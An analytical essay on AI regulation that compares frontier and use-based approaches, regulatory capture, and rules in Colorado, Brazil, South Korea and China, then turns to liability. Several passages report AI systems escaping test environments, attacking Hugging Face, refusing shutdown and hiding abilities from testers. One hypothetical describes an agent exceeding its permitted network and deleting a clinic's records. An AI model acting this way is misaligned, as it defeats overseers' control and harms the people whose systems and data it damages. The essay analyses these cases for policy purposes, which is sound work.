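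David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", repeating a charge he made in 2025. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, while the many companies making small custom models cannot. This is the kind of capture that Stigler described.

The strength of the charge depends on whom the law would cover. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A federal law with the same limit would exempt most of the companies Sacks describes, though it could still burden a growing rival just as that company began to threaten the leaders. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about small models, especially ones people can download and modify, so a broad law would not necessarily be a pretext.

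Sacks has also attacked the motives behind the alarm. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports his suggestion that someone "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure set off the autumn's push for reform. Even if true, this would not show that officials had given Anthropic what it wanted. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed no new law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders. Officials who are tired of a company's chief executive have probably not adopted his worldview, though they might still adopt his definitions.

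Anthropic's critics can point to something more concrete, a confidential bill that the company drafted and circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They also objected that evaluators would not need a licence, although Gomez's story about rating agencies shows how licensing can protect the first firms to obtain it. The bill raised the opposite worry from Sacks's, that Anthropic was privately drafting weaker regulation than it called for in public.

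Others doubt that Amodei should have so much say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company has the most to gain from rules that slow everyone, but it also gives up the most if it slows down voluntarily. Amodei says Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by six weeks.

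### Which government would write the rules?

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which is called preemption. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency used a similar power to free national banks from state lending laws. Both camps' AI proposals include preemption, and whether federal law regulates models or uses affects which state laws would survive.

Under the a16z roadmap, Congress would govern the development of models, while states could still punish harmful uses in areas such as consumer protection, civil rights and child safety. State frontier laws like California's would presumably no longer apply. No equivalent federal law is in force, so Congress would have to pass one to replace them. Nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter against curtailing state AI laws, according to The Daily Upside.

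Amodei opposed a 2025 attempt to block state regulation without passing any federal rules. In his November essay, he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and let states go further in most areas. This was a change of emphasis from the leaked bill, which would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic had called the bill's wording on this point "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

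The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate but agrees with Amodei on this point. He would let federal rules override state laws on deepfakes or child safety but leave states free to regulate frontier models, which is almost the reverse of how a16z would divide federal and state authority. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to legislate, though the White House may resist.

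### Is safety a property of the model?

The use-based view has a better argument than the hammer analogy. In the essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an AI system's output is safe depends largely on context that the model lacks. For example, an honest manager and a fraudster could make the same request for an email urging a colleague to open an attachment before a deadline. The danger lies in the attachment, which the model has no access to. Training the model to refuse would deny the manager help without stopping the fraudster, who could write the email himself. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, as email filters do.

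Wang and Barocas also argue that tests of a general-purpose model may reveal little about how it performs in a particular job. An evaluator can check software that predicts loan defaults against loans whose outcome is already known. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning. Companies that build on the model also change its behaviour through further training and instructions, so a good result for the original model may not hold for the product a customer uses.

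Amodei starts from nearly the opposite premise, that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. This is more convincing for some requests. Far fewer people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a lethal virus spread more easily than to ask for an urgent email, so refusing the virus request hinders fewer legitimate users and may prevent more harm.

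Some dangers also arise regardless of who the user is, or even when a model has no customers. Rules for hospitals, lenders and employers would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face. Laws against hacking might have applied, but only after the attack. Perault's hammer is a poor comparison for a system that can act on its own. Governments do regulate how companies make medicines and aircraft, because acting only after an injury would be too late.

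Downstream companies also cannot repair every fault in the models they build on. A hundred firms selling hiring tools might each have to work around the same bias in a model, while the developer could try to correct it once for all of them. This is an argument for adding duties on the developer while keeping those on downstream firms, since only those firms know how employers will use their tools.

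### How a weak rule for uses can make products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to examine how the two sets of duties interact. Their model has a regulator, a developer that makes a general-purpose system, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. They move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
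2. The developer and specialist agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer invests in safety, or abstains.
4. The specialist adds more safety, or abstains. If both companies have taken part, they share the revenue.

In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the product's final safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. Suppose each unit of final safety brings in 4 units of revenue, which the companies have agreed to split equally, and adding *x* units of safety costs *x*². Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit, for a final safety of 2, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue.

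Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 1.8. The developer knows the specialist must reach 1.8 anyway, so it saves money by doing no safety work itself. The specialist does all of that work and stops at the legal minimum, because going further would cost it more than it earned. The product is less safe than it would have been without the rule.

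| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Safety the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

In the last row, setting minimums for both companies raises safety and increases each company's profit. Each would gain if both invested a little more, but neither can trust the other to do so without a rule. Laufer and colleagues also find that regulating only the developer can fail to achieve the highest levels of safety, so their result supports rules for both companies.

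The rule in this example is "weak", and backfires, because its minimum is below the safety level the companies would have reached anyway. With the same numbers, a minimum of 2.5 for the specialist alone would raise safety, though the specialist would lose nearly all its profit. The model also assumes that safety is a single quantity, that companies obey the rules, and that a specialist can make up for whatever the developer neglected. A firm selling hiring tools might be able to correct some kinds of bias, but it could not make up for an AI model escaping from the developer's servers. The paper therefore shows one way use-based rules can fail, but not how often they do.

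### Are officials who prefer use-based rules less captured?

Britain's white paper of March 2023 and the French, German and Italian paper of that November both favoured regulating how AI is used, which IBM had recommended for years. If sharing a company's wording and benefiting it commercially were enough to prove cognitive capture, the officials behind those papers would be at least as captured as those who spoke of frontier AI.

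Officials may simply have agreed with the idea of regulating uses. Most law already regulates conduct in particular settings, so they could have reached the idea without IBM, and the academic case for it does not depend on IBM's sales. Officials can also take advice from both camps. In its recommendations for the AI Action Plan, a16z advised the Trump administration to regulate harms and leave model development alone. The plan followed only part of this advice, since it also called for tests of frontier models.

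Competition between companies gives officials some protection against capture, because each camp has a reason to expose what the other leaves out. That protection is weaker where the camps agree, and both might be content with a law that did little about either models or uses.

A better test is what officials do after they choose the use-based view. Newsom criticized SB 1047 for ignoring high-risk uses, then signed a law that also ignored them. An official who rejects model-level rules because the real harms happen in hiring and lending should want strong rules for employers and lenders and enough inspectors to enforce them. If she never proposes any, she has in practice adopted a16z's position, even if she has never read it.

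## China, South Korea, Brazil and Colorado: rules built on other categories

In May 2024 Colorado's legislators passed a law that would have required companies to take care not to discriminate when they used AI to decide who got a job, a loan or a home. Sincere supporters of use-based rules ought to pass such a law, but the legislators repealed it two years later, before it took effect.

Colorado and Brazil built their AI rules around decisions and rights, China around what the public reads and sees, and South Korea combined rules for sensitive uses with a compute threshold. These cases help test the charge of cognitive capture. If the frontier framing displaces other remedies, those remedies should do better where officials started from different concerns.

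### Colorado: decisions about people

Colorado's 2024 act was the first comprehensive state law on AI, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make a "consequential decision" about someone, or are a substantial factor in making it, in areas such as hiring, lending, housing, insurance and healthcare. Regardless of model size, the act would have covered a small scoring program that a lender had trained on one laptop, but not even the largest chatbot if a company used it only to write advertisements.

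Developers and deployers (the businesses that use a system) had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. A bank that used AI to refuse loans would have had to notify applicants, let them correct wrong data and offer them an appeal. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law.

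Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it. They could not agree on a revision in 2025, so they postponed the act's effective date from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). A working group that included lawmakers and the offices of the governor and attorney general then tried to reach an agreement. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between people who wanted more consumer protection and people worried about the cost to business. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid Colorado.

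Meanwhile, Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the act's constitutionality. A federal court suspended enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement that applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions.

The new law has no duty of care and requires no annual impact assessments. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it mainly requires disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. People turned down by a tool can get an explanation, ask what data it used and request human reconsideration. Companies no longer have a specific duty to check whether their tools turn down some groups more often than others, though general anti-discrimination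 law still applies. The new law also makes developers liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to, which should help companies that sell general-purpose models.

The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement could start later. LawFuel reported in June that the court's suspension also covers the new law. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes writing detailed rules to request a preliminary injunction, and the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

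Cognitive capture explains little of this. Neither version of the law has a tier for frontier models, and nothing suggests that legislators stopped thinking about discrimination. They gave way to warnings about the state's economy, pressure from Washington and a governor who had doubted the law from the start. Developers also don't all seem to prefer rules for uses. Musk had supported SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on frontier models, but his company sued over this law, which regulates uses.

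### Brazil: the rights of people affected by AI

Brazil's bill began with a committee of jurists, as Brownpipe's *Comissão da Câmara avança na regulamentação da inteligência artificial* explains. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in May 2023, two months before the paper that tied "frontier AI" to danger. The bill's official title gives its subject as the use of AI, according to the Brazilian Senate's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

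Brazil's bill would give people rights against those who use AI on them, such as the right to an explanation and to human review of important decisions. Like the EU's AI Act, it sorts systems by risk. The Senate's text would ban systems that pose "excessive" risks, such as autonomous weapons and technologies that exploit people's vulnerabilities, and set strict rules for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis and border control, according to Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil*. The bill also covers copyright and civil liability, which the American state laws on frontier AI mostly don't address.

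The Brazilian Senate's text includes some duties for general-purpose and generative systems with "systemic risk", a term the EU also uses. But it defines that risk by serious effects on fundamental rights and sets no compute threshold. It therefore regulates models without making dangerous capabilities the central concern.

Senators also took social media algorithms off the high-risk list, which was controversial. The change suited the large platforms, but a senator worried about free speech might have wanted it without hearing from them.

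The Senate approved the bill unanimously on 10 December 2024. Hugo Motta, president of the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, later agreed on a timetable with a vote on 27 May 2026. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the missed date to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the approaching elections. On 9 June, Motta said the Chamber was still working on its text and needed to talk to the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. By late August there was still no date for a vote.

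A constitutional problem added to the delay. Only the executive may propose new administrative structures, so the government had to submit a second bill in December 2025 to set up the system of regulators. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act* adds that the Senate will have to vote again if the Chamber makes significant changes to the main bill.

Other Brazilian authorities have gone ahead with rules for particular uses. Since August 2026 the Federal Council of Medicine has required doctors to make the final decision on diagnoses and prohibited AI systems from giving a diagnosis directly to a patient. The telecoms regulator requires operators to follow principles that include non-discrimination. The data protection authority is supervising three companies as they test AI products, including one for managing railways. In June a committee of the Chamber approved a separate consumer bill with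 a right to human review and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

Officials with this agenda clearly still pay attention to how AI is used. Brazil still has no general AI law, and gridlock can help companies that oppose regulation as much as any framing of risk could.

### South Korea: sensitive uses and a borrowed number

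South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by the IAPP, divides the law into three tracks: transparency for generative and "high-impact" AI, broader duties for high-impact AI, and safety requirements for frontier models.

The high-impact category covers ten sectors. The list includes the assessment of school pupils and decisions about public services, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. A company that sells software for grading pupils would have to explain its main criteria, provide for a person to intervene, make a plan to protect users and document what it has done. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the company must also "make an effort" to assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand, which is a softer duty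 than being required to assess them.

The frontier track applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which the government's enforcement decree calls "high-performance" AI. Operators must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, manage incidents and submit reports. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, and then both sets of duties apply.

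The figure of 10²⁶ came from the United States. The Asia Business Daily reported that it reflected a US national security memorandum, and the Korean government mentioned the American standard in its explanation of the decree. South Korea's science ministry published the draft decree in September 2025, after Trump had revoked the Biden order that used the same figure.

This shows how a concept can spread without anyone lobbying for it. Korean officials needed a number, and another government had one. If developers had any influence, it was indirect, through the example figure in the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues.

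South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is more lenient than the EU's 10²⁵. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU, but its developer would have no duties under South Korea's frontier track. According to the Asia Business Daily, no model in the world had reached the Korean threshold as of September 2025, although the government expected some to do so soon.

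Industry groups worried more about the rest of the law than about its compute threshold. No model had yet crossed the threshold, so companies had little reason to fight hard over it. In its comments on the draft decree, CCIA (2025), a trade association for large technology companies, listed serious concerns about transparency, the process for deciding what counts as high-impact, and impact assessments. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, called the compute threshold "blunt", but it criticised the labelling duty in the same phrase.

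IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the draft decree made the law's regulatory functions "largely symbolic" by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. The government had also renamed the central oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee. The ministry consulted civic groups and experts as well as industry. South Korea's government openly wanted to build up a national AI industry, and officials with that aim will often agree with companies about regulation. Kwak would see this as a social purpose that regulators and industry share, although here the government may have had it first.

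### China: testing what a chatbot tells the public

Since 2023, China has required many AI services to pass an assessment before launch, a requirement that grew out of censorship. Matt Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), begins with Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose stories for each reader and so threatened the Communist Party's control over what people saw. Face-swapping videos then drew officials' attention to deepfakes. These worries moved through the bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020, and three sets of rules followed, on recommendation algorithms (2021), "deep synthesis" such as deepfakes (2022) and generative AI (2023).

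Sheehan attributes these rules to mid-level bureaucrats, academics, technologists, journalists and policy researchers at platform companies, disputing the common belief that China's leaders dictated them. Industry therefore contributed here too, but mainly through companies that ran news feeds and video apps.

The first set of rules introduced algorithm filing. A company whose recommendation algorithm can sway public opinion has to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and describe what it does. The regulator's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) extended filing to generative AI. They also require providers to keep out banned content, take effective steps against discrimination, and not use their algorithms, data or platforms to create a monopoly. Providers must also label AI-generated content.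 The consultancy Asia Growth Partners gives the example of a virtual character on social media, which users must not mistake for a person. Since September 2025, separate rules have required hidden markers in a file's metadata as well as visible labels.

Article 17 of the measures requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms if their services have "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization" (CYRILLA's translation). This broad phrase can cover most public chatbots. It comes from rules that the regulator issued in 2018 for internet services such as forums and live streaming.

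The technical standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) explains how to do the assessment. It comes from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The provider first checks where its training data came from and samples it for illegal material. It then puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 risks, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and the leaking of trade secrets. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. This limit stops a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. The provider gives its results to the authorities, and the service cannot properly enter the market until it has completed the process.

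China's assessment is thus a form of pre-deployment evaluation with more legal force than Britain's, and frontier developers had no influence on it. Chinese officials arrived at a similar procedure through regulating news feeds and live streams, which counts against the argument that governments test models before release only because OpenAI or Anthropic suggested it.

British testers check whether a model can break into a network, while Chinese assessors mostly check what it will tell the public. A model that refuses every question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests could still be highly capable of hacking. The Chinese measures also exclude research and tools that a business doesn't offer to the public, so they would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face during a test.

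### How loss of control entered Chinese documents

Sheehan told the China Media Project that, until mid-2023, AI regulation in China was about managing public opinion. Before ChatGPT, the science ministry was the only part of the government that mentioned safety in the frontier sense. It had referred explicitly to the loss of human control, but this idea had no influence on the main rules.

The idea that AI might escape human control reached the Chinese internet regulator's documents in September 2024, when TC260 published an AI safety framework under the regulator's guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the framework and the measures that followed. The framework did not rule out that a future AI might copy itself, gain resources on its own and compete with humans for control. A second version in 2025 added the possibility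 of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, under which developers should be able to detect and block improper behaviour. That July, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September. It warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development and calls for shared guidelines on catastrophic risk. It also cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment into real systems. Much of this is similar to what a British or American safety institute might write.

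The same document also covers biased algorithms, robots that injure people, and foreign export controls on chips. It proposes to grade risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. This combines the two approaches, since the first criterion belongs to the use-based approach and the second to the frontier approach.

These frameworks are guidance, and the binding rules have changed much less than the language officials use. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that the authorities still focus mainly on information security and content, and that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to win support. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near future. It is also unclear what Xi meant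 by "control". Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, noted that the word can mean political control or cybersecurity in Chinese policy, and doubted that his speech showed concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it.

Chinese companies had an opportunity to persuade officials to take the subject up, since Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists industry enterprises among those that helped prepare the third framework. But they seem unlikely to have been the main influence, because the Asia Society found that China's leading developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of their own.

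The evidence is better for scientists and policy advisers. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. More prominent people later took it up, including Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. They also took part in international discussions of frontier risk, and their efforts led to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders launched in France in early 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Western developers' ideas could have reached Beijing through those discussions, because company staff belong to the same research circles. Even if they did, advisers picking up ideas at international meetings is very different from an industry steering its own regulator.

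A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* mainly credited the technology itself, and partly groups within China that raised the issue. The timing supports this. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Chinese decision-makers saw foundation-model safety as a distant problem while their own models lagged. They became more interested as those models approached the frontier. In August 2026 one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

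Chinese officials have also distanced themselves from the American companies most closely associated with frontier risk. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". The ministry's response is unsurprising, since a slowdown might have locked in America's lead, but it shows that a government can accept much of what a developer says about the risks while rejecting what it proposes to do about them.

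China may next use its existing security assessment to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. China could add tests of hacking ability to the assessment without creating a new institution. Choosing good tests would be harder, because the science of measuring AI safety is still immature in China and elsewhere.

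### What the comparison can and cannot settle

| | What the rules attach to | Who did most to shape them | Frontier element | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Consequential decisions about people | State legislators, then years of bargaining with business and consumer groups | None | Narrower law due in January 2027, with enforcement suspended |
| Brazil | The rights of people affected by AI, and high-risk uses | A committee of jurists and the Senate | Duties for "systemic risk", defined by effects on rights | Stalled in the Chamber of Deputies |
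| South Korea | High-impact uses, and models above a compute threshold | Legislators and the science ministry | 10²⁶ operations, a figure taken from the United States | In force since January 2026 |
| China | Services that can influence the public | The internet regulator, with academics and platform companies | Loss of control and catastrophic risk, in guidance | Content rules in force; frontier guidance expanding |

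Industry also influenced rules built on uses. Colorado's law lost its strongest duties after companies warned that they would stay away, and South Korea's decree softened a law that was already fairly mild. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that even China's final rules on AI companions in April 2026 were gentler overall than the draft, though stricter about children. Its account does not establish that companies caused these changes. Use-based laws may attract more opposition than frontier laws because they affect far more companies.

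Colorado's experience also helps in judging whether concern about frontier risk led the EU to delay its duties for hiring tools. Colorado's law had no frontier tier, yet the state postponed similar duties and then dropped them. Cost and business opposition can evidently weaken such rules without the frontier framing.

Regulators did not have to start from the idea of frontier risk. Brazilian jurists and Colorado legislators wrote long, detailed texts on AI without it, and Chinese officials built a working system of pre-release checks around a different danger. But regulators have found it harder to avoid adding frontier risk to their other concerns. South Korea included a compute threshold in its law, and Chinese officials came to describe some of the same risks as American developers, despite strong political reasons to distrust them.

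The main weakness of the comparison is that most leading developers are American and none is based in Brazil. Brazilian deputies who ignore frontier models may do so because Brazil has none to regulate and little power over a laboratory in San Francisco. In that case, their lack of interest is poor evidence that they would have stayed independent if OpenAI were based in São Paulo. Colorado also has no leading developer, and South Korea's threshold covered no existing model when officials drafted it.

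China is the only one of the four with developers close to the frontier, and its officials started to take frontier risk seriously as those developers caught up. This timing is consistent with both capture and a response to real danger, because stronger companies have more influence and more dangerous models. But China's leading developers have shown little enthusiasm for the subject, which counts against capture.

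## Liability: was it displaced by safety frameworks?

Brazil's AI bill includes rules on who pays when AI does damage, which the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly don't address. If safety frameworks displaced another remedy, liability is an obvious candidate, because losing one large lawsuit could cost a developer far more than publishing a framework.

### Negligence and strict liability

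Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation, so a court judges the developer only after the harm, whereas testing takes place before release. How much this encourages developers to take care beforehand depends on the standard the court applies.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that maintains computer networks. The agent goes beyond its customer's network and deletes a clinic's records, which costs the clinic $2 million. More testing would have cut the chance of this accident from 10% to 2%.

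Under *negligence*, the clinic has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. One common test of reasonable care compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Here the extra testing would have prevented an expected loss of $160,000 (8% of $2 million). If the testing cost $100,000, the developer should have done it and owes the clinic $2 million. If it cost $500,000, skipping it was reasonable and the clinic bears the loss.

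Under *strict liability*, the developer pays in both cases if the clinic can show that the agent caused the damage. This gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court would think of, and to consider whether to release the agent at all.

American law applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI belongs with them. Product sellers face another version of strict liability, in which the injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, rely on this version in their suit against OpenAI. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an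 ordinary customer would expect.

### Charging developers for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could pay for them. The threat of having to pay compensation gives a developer little reason to reduce the risk of a disaster that would bankrupt or destroy it anyway. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, paid on top of compensation, in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

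Suppose that releasing the network agent carries a 2% chance of a $100 million accident that a court could handle, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion, and the developer would bear almost none of it under ordinary compensation. Since the smaller accident happens in only one release out of fifty, a court would have to add $50 billion to the award whenever it happened to make the developer face the full $1 billion before release.

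The arithmetic shows the idea's appeal and its main practical difficulty, which is that nobody can measure a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $5 billion, and a jury would have to choose between the two estimates based on testimony from rival experts.

Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making catastrophe less likely. Replying to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted this and said the formula should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. The award should be large if better testing of the agent would have reduced both risks, and small if the accident came from a fault unrelated to the catastrophe.

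Three older objections apply to liability for AI in general.

- **Insolvency.** Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after families had sued it over the deaths of children. It had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed its high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities", in a court filing that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes, so lawsuits were only part of the cause. But anyone who wins damages from a bankrupt company has to queue with its other creditors.

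- **Causation.** A widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed her husband. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. Proof would be harder still if a terrorist had combined the advice of four chatbots and a textbook.

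- **Delay.** Courts act only after someone has suffered, and they are slow. Many cases also settle, which helps the family concerned but leaves other developers unsure what the law requires, a problem that AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* discusses.

By February 2026, when he spoke at Harvard College (2026), Weil had added an insurance requirement that would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. This would partly address insolvency, and insurers could demand precautions before any accident. Insurers would also need to know what a model can do, which would bring back the tests that frontier rules rely on. Liability and capability testing are therefore less opposed than the crowding-out charge implies.

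### What legislators did with liability

The people who developed the frontier framing knew about liability and ranked it second. Markus Anderljung, who led the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, wrote an article with Matthew van der Merwe and Ketan Ramakrishnan that described tort law as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrived. Weil (2024) shared their fears but openly disagreed, replying in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers can impose risks on other people without paying for them.

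The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. It was meant to make causation easier to prove. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the company had broken a relevant duty, such as one in the AI Act, the court could often have presumed that the breach had caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

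In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement. Safety frameworks probably did not cause the withdrawal. The directive was a companion to the AI Act's rules on how AI is used, and the EU later postponed those rules too, after complaints from industry and member states. A general wish to reduce the regulatory burden on business could explain both decisions.

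Europeans kept the right to sue. A separate 2024 directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts have also applied older law to chatbots. DLA Piper (2026) describes a German case from that year in which the court held a company liable for its chatbot's false claims and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The court permitted an appeal.

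California's vetoed SB 1047 fits poorly with the theory that safety frameworks crowded out liability, because Anthropic, a leading developer, wanted the bill to rely more on liability. It sought amendments to move the bill away from enforcement before a catastrophe and towards judgement by courts after one. The version that legislators passed included a duty of "reasonable care", the negligence standard.

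Its successor, SB 53, kept the published framework but not that duty. Taken alone, this is the best example of a framework replacing liability. But legislators are unlikely to have forgotten the duty, since it had been near the centre of a long public fight. Illinois legislators went further and amended their frontier bill to make clear that it created no civil liability, which shows that they had considered liability too.

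Congress has also considered liability. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, after parents of teenagers who had died told a Senate committee about their children's use of chatbots. The bill, which has not become law, would treat AI systems as products and let victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue. States could still pass stronger protections. AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability* lists supporters including the American Association for Justice (the trial lawyers' association), the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center. Trial lawyers stand to gain from the bill, as developers do from lenient frameworks, so the lawyers' support is no better evidence of the public interest than the developers' is.

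### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

A safety framework would displace liability most directly if following it stopped people from suing. Some proposals come close to this.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that the government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers that chose to join would have to meet a "heightened standard of care" and, in return, would gain protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. People could still sue them under consumer protection and civil rights statutes.

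If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue the developer. If the model attacked the hospital without anyone asking it to, no customer would have misused it and the protection presumably would not apply. The hardest cases lie in between, such as when a distressed user harms himself after months of conversation with a chatbot. The developer might call this misuse, and the user's family might call it a defect.

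Ball wrote the paper while he was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private certification, and also held posts at the Mercatus Center and the Foundation for American Innovation. The views are his own. Among the people he thanks are Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Martin Casado of a16z, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53. They may not agree with the proposal, but Ball evidently tried it out on people on several sides of the debate.

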